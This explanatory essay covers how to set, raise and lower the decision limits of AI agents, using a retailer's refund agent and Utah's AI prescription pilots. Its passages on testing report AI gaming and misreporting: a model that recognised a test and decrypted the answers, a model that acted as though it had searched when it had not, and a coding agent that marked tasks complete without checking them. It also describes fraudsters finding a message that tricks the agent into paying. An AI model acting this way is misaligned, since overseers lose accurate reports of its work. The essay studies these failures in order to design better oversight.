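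Test scores can mislead about skill as well as safety. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised a test of finding obscure information online and decrypted the answers. Tests may also be too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work for very long periods failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed.

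Since test results can be too high or too low, the retailer can't correct them by subtracting a standard amount. It should use tests to reject bad agents and use live decisions as the evidence for raising the limit. If it chooses its audit sample at random after the agent has decided, the agent can't predict which claims someone will check. For claims above the limit, which clerks still decide, the agent should receive the same instructions and files it would get if its decision counted.

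### New versions and new frauds

A new version of the model may fix some mistakes and introduce others, so the old version's record is only partial evidence about it. Williams and colleagues tried to predict such changes by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next reply. They generally predicted the rate of each kind of misbehaviour to within a factor of two to five. If the refund agent's true error rate were five times the forecast, the break-even stake would be $250 instead of $1,250.

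The researchers' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They were predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. They think the biggest errors came mainly from differences between their simulation and the live system, which developers can reduce. They also note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million.

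The retailer's task is easier because each claim ends in payment or refusal. The retailer can run last month's 10,000 claims through the new version and have clerks review only those on which the two versions disagree. Suppose there are 150, and the new version is right on 100 of them. It then makes 50 fewer errors than the old version, lowering the error rate from 2% to 1.5%. Reviewing those 150 claims costs $2,250, compared with $150,000 for all 10,000. But this method can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the retailer needs a proper audit to establish the old version's 2% error rate.

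Customers' behaviour can also change. A sample of 3,000 payments with no errors rules out an error rate above 0.1% only for claims like those in the sample. If a fraudster then finds a message that always gets the agent to pay, the error rate on the fraudster's claims is 100%. Raising the limit makes it more profitable to look for such a message, so the agent's earlier record may no longer predict its error rate after the limit is raised.

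Random samples from before the fraud can't reveal this weakness, so the retailer also needs testers who try to trick the agent. Zhou and colleagues stress that failing to find a weakness is little evidence that the system is robust unless the testers were good enough to find any weakness that existed. The cap on total exposure is better protection here, because it limits the loss even if every payment is wrong.

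### Comparing the agent with people

All these methods require the retailer to decide how accurate the agent must be. One answer is that the agent should make no more errors than the clerks it would replace. If clerks get 4% of claims wrong and the agent gets 2%, keeping the clerks until the agent reaches 1% means more wrong decisions in the meantime. Kalra and Paddock likewise note that failing to recognise a safer self-driving car could needlessly prolong the risks from human drivers.

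Comparing the agent with the clerks can also be fairer than holding it to a fixed target when people disagree about the right answer. If the same auditors check both sets of decisions without knowing who made them, a strict auditor will be equally strict with both.

But comparisons can take a lot of data. If the agent's error rate is 2% and the clerks' is 4%, the retailer needs to audit about 900 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the agent is better. If the clerks' rate is 2.5%, it needs about 11,000 from each. The retailer could instead ask only for evidence that the agent isn't much worse than the clerks, which takes fewer cases if the agent is actually better.

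The human error rate can also be hard to measure. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many minor crashes go unreported. At the refund desk, the result depends on whether the retailer compares the agent with its best clerks or its newest ones, and on how much time the clerks have for each claim.

People who prefer an absolute standard object that human performance may itself be unacceptable. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud accusations that involved staff were wrong, and a computer that got 40% wrong would have had a lower error rate but still been unacceptable. Average error rates also leave out the risk that one agent will repeat the same mistake on every claim.

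The threshold depends on whether a clerk's check is worth its cost, so even an agent that is less accurate than the clerks can usefully handle $20 claims. Comparing the agent with the clerks doesn't settle the threshold, because it shows only who should decide if just one of them can.

The retailer could reasonably use both standards, requiring the agent to do at least as well as experienced clerks on ordinary errors and setting a fixed maximum rate for severe ones. But if that maximum is 1 in 10,000, proving that the agent meets it takes about 30,000 cases without a severe error, which may be more than the retailer will ever have. It would then do better to restrict what the agent can do, so that the retailer can tolerate even the worst possible mistake.

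## Raising, lowering and suspending the limit

The refund agent's limit rises after good audit results only if someone raises it, and someone has to act again if the agent gets worse. Promotion raises the threshold for one kind of decision, and demotion lowers it. Suspension removes the agent's authority over those decisions until people understand what went wrong.

Researchers proposed several rules for these changes in 2026, but tests of the rules have so far been small or simulated. Regulators in Utah and California have had to decide how much authority real systems should have.

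### A rule for promotion and demotion

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that an agent should earn authority separately for each skill. A refund agent could then pay claims on its own but still need approval to refuse them. The agent at first only watches people work, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then produces outputs that a person approves before they take effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

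A person alone decides when the agent may start drafting. For later promotions, the software divides the agent's work into blocks of consecutive outputs and calculates a correction rate, the share of outputs in a block that needed a human correction. A promotion has four conditions:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three blocks earlier.
2. The correction rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling.
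3. If the organisation has a validated way to score quality, a large enough share of the outputs reaches an acceptable score.
4. A person explicitly approves the promotion, and the software records the approval.

The software automatically lowers the agent's authority when the correction rate passes a separate limit, or when the agent's inputs look too different from those it has handled before. To regain its authority, the agent has to meet the promotion conditions again and get a new approval. It makes sense to require approval only for promotion, because waiting for a manager to demote the agent would leave customers exposed to errors, whereas a late promotion wastes some of the clerks' time.

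However, an agent that needed no corrections three blocks ago can't meet the requirement that its correction rate fall. An agent that steadily needs corrections on 0.5% of its outputs, with 200 outputs per block, will meet the requirement only by chance, about a third of the time. The requirement suits an agent that is still learning how a particular professional works, which is the case Weber and Taneja have in mind. A retailer with a mature agent could drop it.

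The retailer should also compare the ceiling with the upper bound on the error rate, instead of the rate it observed. Weber and Taneja don't say how long a block should be or where to set the ceiling.

The experiment tested whether software can track quality, but it did not test the promotion rule, because no agent gained or lost authority. A model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 before any human checked them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the first model received material on how one professional works. It fell to 0.930 when the topic changed, and returned to 0.957 with a different way of producing answers.

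### Proof of work and expiring evidence

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, want evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its work. From 45 sessions in which one developer used a coding agent, they estimate that 23% of the episodes with code changes ended without any check after the last edit. The agent marked 322 tasks complete after editing, 186 of them with no check in between. The refund agent would make the same kind of unsupported claim if it recorded a laptop as returned before the courier had scanned the parcel.

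Khan and Kumar K S propose five levels of autonomy, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended. For example, agents could build on each other's work only after checks supported at least 95% of their claims to have finished something. In the developer's sessions, checks supported 42%. An agent would lose a level automatically if its results got worse, perhaps after a model upgrade.

The levels and targets are only proposals, and the prototype observes agents without controlling them. The prototype records whether a check ran but not whether the code passed, so an agent could meet the 95% target by running tests that fail. Khan and Kumar K S plan to fix this in their first round of improvements.

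Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes two ways evidence can stop supporting an agent's authority. It can become invalid, for instance by expiring, or it can remain valid but no longer apply to current conditions. If a company tested a trading agent in calm markets and prices then became volatile, the test results would still be valid, but they would be a poor guide to how the agent would perform. The software would cut the agent's authority before the agent made any mistake, perhaps by lowering its trading limits or requiring approval. The authority could recover when the evidence applied again, up to a ceiling a person had set.

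Shajari also deals with actions that are already under way. Suppose the refund agent approves an $1,800 payment at 5 pm, to go out overnight, and the agent's limit falls to $1,250 at 6 pm. Each approval carries a version number for the authority behind it, so the payment software can detect an outdated approval and stop the payment.

| | *The Digital Apprentice* | *Soei* | Assurance-conditioned authorisation |
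|---|---|---|---|
| What raises authority | Few corrections and a person's approval | Meeting the evidence targets for the next level | Evidence that is valid and applies to current conditions |
| What lowers it | Too many corrections, or unfamiliar inputs | Worse results in use or on repeated tests | Evidence that expires or no longer applies |
| What the researchers tested | Answer quality on small sets of prompts | How often one developer's coding agent had proof of its work | Changes of authority in simulated trading |
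| What remains a proposal | Promoting and demoting a working agent | The levels, the targets and their enforcement | Use in real trading or any other field |

In Shajari's simulation, authority shrank and recovered as intended, and the software rejected outdated orders. But the method can respond only to changes reported to it, so if nobody tells the software that the retailer has started selling furniture, it will keep relying on evidence from kettles and headphones.

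The proposals differ on how an agent regains authority after its limit has been lowered. Weber and Taneja want a person to approve every return to a higher level, while Shajari's software can restore authority by itself. Automatic restoration seems reasonable after a temporary outside problem, such as a failure of the courier's tracking system. After the agent's own mistakes, a person should confirm that someone has fixed the cause before the limit is raised again.

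### Why promotion and demotion need different levels

Suppose the retailer audits 300 random claims a month and uses a 1% error rate as the threshold for both raising and lowering the agent's limit. If the agent's true error rate is a steady 1%, the sample will contain three errors on average, but four or more in about 35% of months. The limit would keep falling and rising even though the agent hadn't changed. Clerks would get sudden batches of extra work, and customers with similar claims would get different treatment from month to month.

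A gap between the levels prevents most of this. If the retailer demotes the agent only after seven or more errors, which is just over 2% of the sample, an agent with a 1% error rate will be demoted in about 3% of months. If the error rate jumps to 4%, the retailer has about a 95% chance of demoting the agent in the first month. If it rises only to 2%, demotion will take two or three months on average. A larger sample would shorten that delay.

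A promotion also needs more proof than a demotion. It exposes more people to the agent's mistakes, so the retailer should have strong evidence that the agent is good enough. A reasonable suspicion is enough for a demotion, because a mistaken one mostly wastes money and time. It does more harm if there aren't enough clerks to take over, so the retailer should keep enough trained staff for a demotion even when the agent normally does the work.

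### Audits after routine review ends

A correction rate stops being informative when people stop checking the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent now acts alone, clerks review 5% of its decisions, and they notice 60% of the errors in those they review. If the agent gets 10% of claims wrong, clerks will correct only 0.3% of its decisions. Software that divided corrections by total decisions would rate the agent as excellent and never demote it.

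The retailer therefore has to keep checking a random sample and calculate the error rate from that sample alone, not from complaints. Checking only the cases the agent finds difficult would miss mistakes it makes confidently.

Weber and Taneja recommend testing the auditors too, through periodic seeded checks that mix a few deliberately wrong decisions with the real ones. If the auditors find only half of the planted errors, the retailer should improve the auditing before it trusts a low error rate.

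### What Utah's stages can prove

Nolla Health's acne pilot in Utah starts with prior review for the first 100 patients, then moves to daily checks, and then to a weekly sample until the pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Published accounts differ on whether the daily checks end with the 500th patient or the 600th.

Even after a clean record over these stages, the system could still make rare, dangerous mistakes, and the real record may not be clean. ASCO AI in Oncology reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, physicians would disagree about 4 times in the first 100 patients and 20 times in the next 500. The disagreement rate estimated from the second stage would then be roughly 2.5–6%. That rate might be acceptable if the physicians only preferred a similar cream, but not if they thought the treatment was unsafe.

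The weekly sample can reveal a large decline in accuracy much sooner than a small one. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 5% are wrong, the first error will turn up within two weeks on average. If 0.5% are wrong, it will take about ten weeks.

Reaching a certain number of patients also shouldn't be enough for promotion. The Utah Department of Commerce says that for the company Legion's system, which renews psychiatric medication, to pass, physicians have to agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% has about a 13% chance of passing the first stage by luck, but almost no chance of passing the second.

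The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) uses the same patient numbers for Doctronic's system, which renews a wider range of drugs, followed by monthly checks of 5–10% of renewals. It lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage but not the results it needs to advance. This lets the state use its judgement but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a promotion was justified.

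Seven months after the pilot began, Doctronic was still in the first stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in the first five months, well below Legion's pass mark. The figure rises to 97% if it includes cases where the first physician asked for more information but a second approved the renewal. But seeking a second opinion only after a disagreement can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer method would also send a second physician some of the renewals that the first had approved.

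A physician who disagrees with the system may be the one who is wrong. According to slides from the State of Utah, the reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. But they judged each renewal from information the system had collected. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. If the system doesn't ask about a new symptom, the physician may approve the renewal too, and the agreement will count as a success.

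Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals, because physicians thought the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. If Doctronic does this, the earlier results will partly describe a different system. The state should then restart the count, at least for the kinds of cases the adjustment affects.

### Waymo's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but left the rest of their driving authority in place, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but a week later its cars were still giving more than half a million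 rides a week on city streets.

In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is enough driving to establish a large difference in injuries. But an average over all roads is weak evidence of how the cars handle freeway closures, and the analysis ended months before the incident. Several cars also made the same mistake, which suggests a shared fault that could affect the whole fleet.

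California was therefore right not to rely on the crash record alone, but a long ban could do harm. If Waymo's cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, passengers who switch to human drivers face a greater risk of injury. The state should use Waymo's freeway record to compare that risk with the danger from the fault. To get the ban lifted, Waymo should have to show that its cars now recognise many kinds of closure and obey police, which another million safe miles in cities would do little to show.

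### British Columbia's $5,000 limit

A limit can also stay the same for years for reasons that have little to do with performance. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal has had a $5,000 limit for small claims since it began hearing them in 2017. Canadian prices have risen by more than a quarter since then, so the tribunal's authority over small claims has shrunk in real terms, although nobody decided to reduce it.

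The province has set much higher limits for other kinds of claim. In 2019 it let the tribunal decide vehicle injury claims worth up to ten times the small claims limit. Trial lawyers challenged this, arguing that the constitution reserves such cases for the courts. A judge agreed in 2021, but the Court of Appeal restored the tribunal's power in 2022. The province added intimate image claims in 2024 and raised their limit fifteenfold in 2026.

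People make the tribunal's decisions, so this history isn't evidence about trust in AI, but it shows that politics, money and law can influence a limit more than error rates do. The province had a financial reason to want a cheaper process for injury claims because it owns its main vehicle insurer, which had been losing money. An audit of decided cases would be better evidence for or against a higher small claims limit than the tribunal's low rate of judicial review.

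### Who decides, and for how long

In Utah, 11 of the 14 members of the Medical Licensing Board signed the April 2026 letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. State officials refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. They also said that the state had no financial interest in the result and that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

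The refusal was reasonable at that stage, because the system had no decision authority to suspend. That argument will be weaker once physicians review decisions only afterwards. A medical board should then be able to order a short pause, since a few weeks of delay would usually do less harm than a dangerous fault. But physicians may also lose income to an AI system, so a board could misuse this power. The harm from misuse would be limited if the pause ended after 30 days unless the AI office extended it.

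Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer advocacy group, objects that staged pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is true of almost any promotion to greater autonomy. The objection matters most for irreversible decisions, because a weekly check can't help a patient the system has already seriously harmed. For acne creams, carefully checking a random sample of prescriptions may protect patients better than having a physician approve hundreds without much attention.

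Companies have strong reasons to want the limit on their AI systems raised, so whoever measures a system's error rate should not gain from a low one. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. A physician's review of each prescription could easily cost more than that, so the business may depend on reaching the stage where physicians check only a sample. Doctronic wants to add more drugs, and its own physicians produced the early results, although the state has begun an independent review.

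Liability creates some pressure in the other direction. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from excluding its liability for harm that the system causes. But it also requires every party, including Nolla, to sign any change to the safety protocol, and a company shouldn't be able to veto a reduction in its own system's autonomy. The Doctronic draft was better in this respect, because it let the office's director change the protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division.

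Inertia can be as strong as commercial pressure. A manager who raises a limit may get the blame for the next expensive mistake, but hardly anyone will complain if the limit stays too low. Excessive caution causes many small delays and fees, so it rarely becomes a scandal. Caution can also delay the evidence needed to judge whether it is excessive. For example, the Utah Office of AI Policy plans to measure most of the Doctronic pilot's benefits only in the later stages.

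An expiry date helps with both problems because it forces someone to look at the evidence again. Utah's agreements last 12 months, though companies can seek extensions. But a fixed term can end too soon. Doctronic signed its agreement in January 2026 and was still in the first stage seven months later, so a 12-month term might end before the state learned much about how the system performs without prior review.

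The retailer should put an expiry date on low limits as well as high ones. Otherwise, expiry dates would only reduce the agent's authority. When a high limit expires, it should fall to the last level the retailer has good evidence for. When a low limit expires, a named manager should have to raise it or give reasons for keeping it.

### A year at the refund desk

Suppose the retailer starts the year with a $1,250 limit and a new version of the agent that gets about 1% of all claims wrong. It wants to raise the limit to $2,500, and about 160 claims a month fall between those amounts. It adopts these rules:

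- **Promotion:** An audit of claims just above the current limit must rule out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence. The head of customer care, who doesn't manage the review budget, must then approve the higher limit, for six months at most.
- **Demotion:** The limit drops one step automatically if auditors find seven or more errors in a month's random sample of 300 claims, or if the supplier changes the model.
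- **Suspension:** Clerks take over one kind of claim if auditors find two errors with the same cause. All payments stop if the total reaches the cap on exposure.

| Month | What happens | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Clerks decide 480 claims between $1,250 and $2,500 while the agent records its own answers, and auditors find one error in those answers | $1,250 |
| April | The head of customer care approves the promotion until the end of September | $2,500 |
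| June | Auditors find 4 errors in 300 claims | $2,500 |
| August | Auditors find 5 errors, including 3 wrongful refusals of the same headphones | $2,500, but clerks decide all claims for those headphones |
| October | The approval has expired and the supplier has changed the model | $1,250 |
| November | The new model passes its audit and the head of customer care approves the higher limit again | $2,500 |

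The June result is worse than the 1% needed for promotion, but it is below the demotion level and could easily be chance, so nothing changes. In August the total is still below seven, but all three headphone errors occurred because the agent misread a new returns policy. It is wrongly refusing about 100 claims a month, worth $80 each. The retailer suspends the agent's authority over those claims, corrects the instructions, and pays the customers already refused.

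In October the retailer tests the new model on 640 claims, 480 that auditors have already decided and 160 new ones. It decides in advance to allow two errors, and the model makes two.

The higher limit is in force for eight months and saves 1,280 reviews, or $19,200. If the agent gets 0.5% of those claims wrong and their average value is $1,800, skipping the reviews adds about $6,900 in losses. The 640 audits behind the two promotions cost another $9,600, so raising the limit saves the retailer only about $2,700 over the year.

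The monthly audits cost much more, at $54,000 a year. The headphones mistake costs customers $8,000 a month, so the audits would pay for themselves if they stopped mistakes like it about seven months sooner than complaints would have. In this example, most of the benefit of auditing comes from catching errors in small claims that no stakes threshold would have sent to a clerk.
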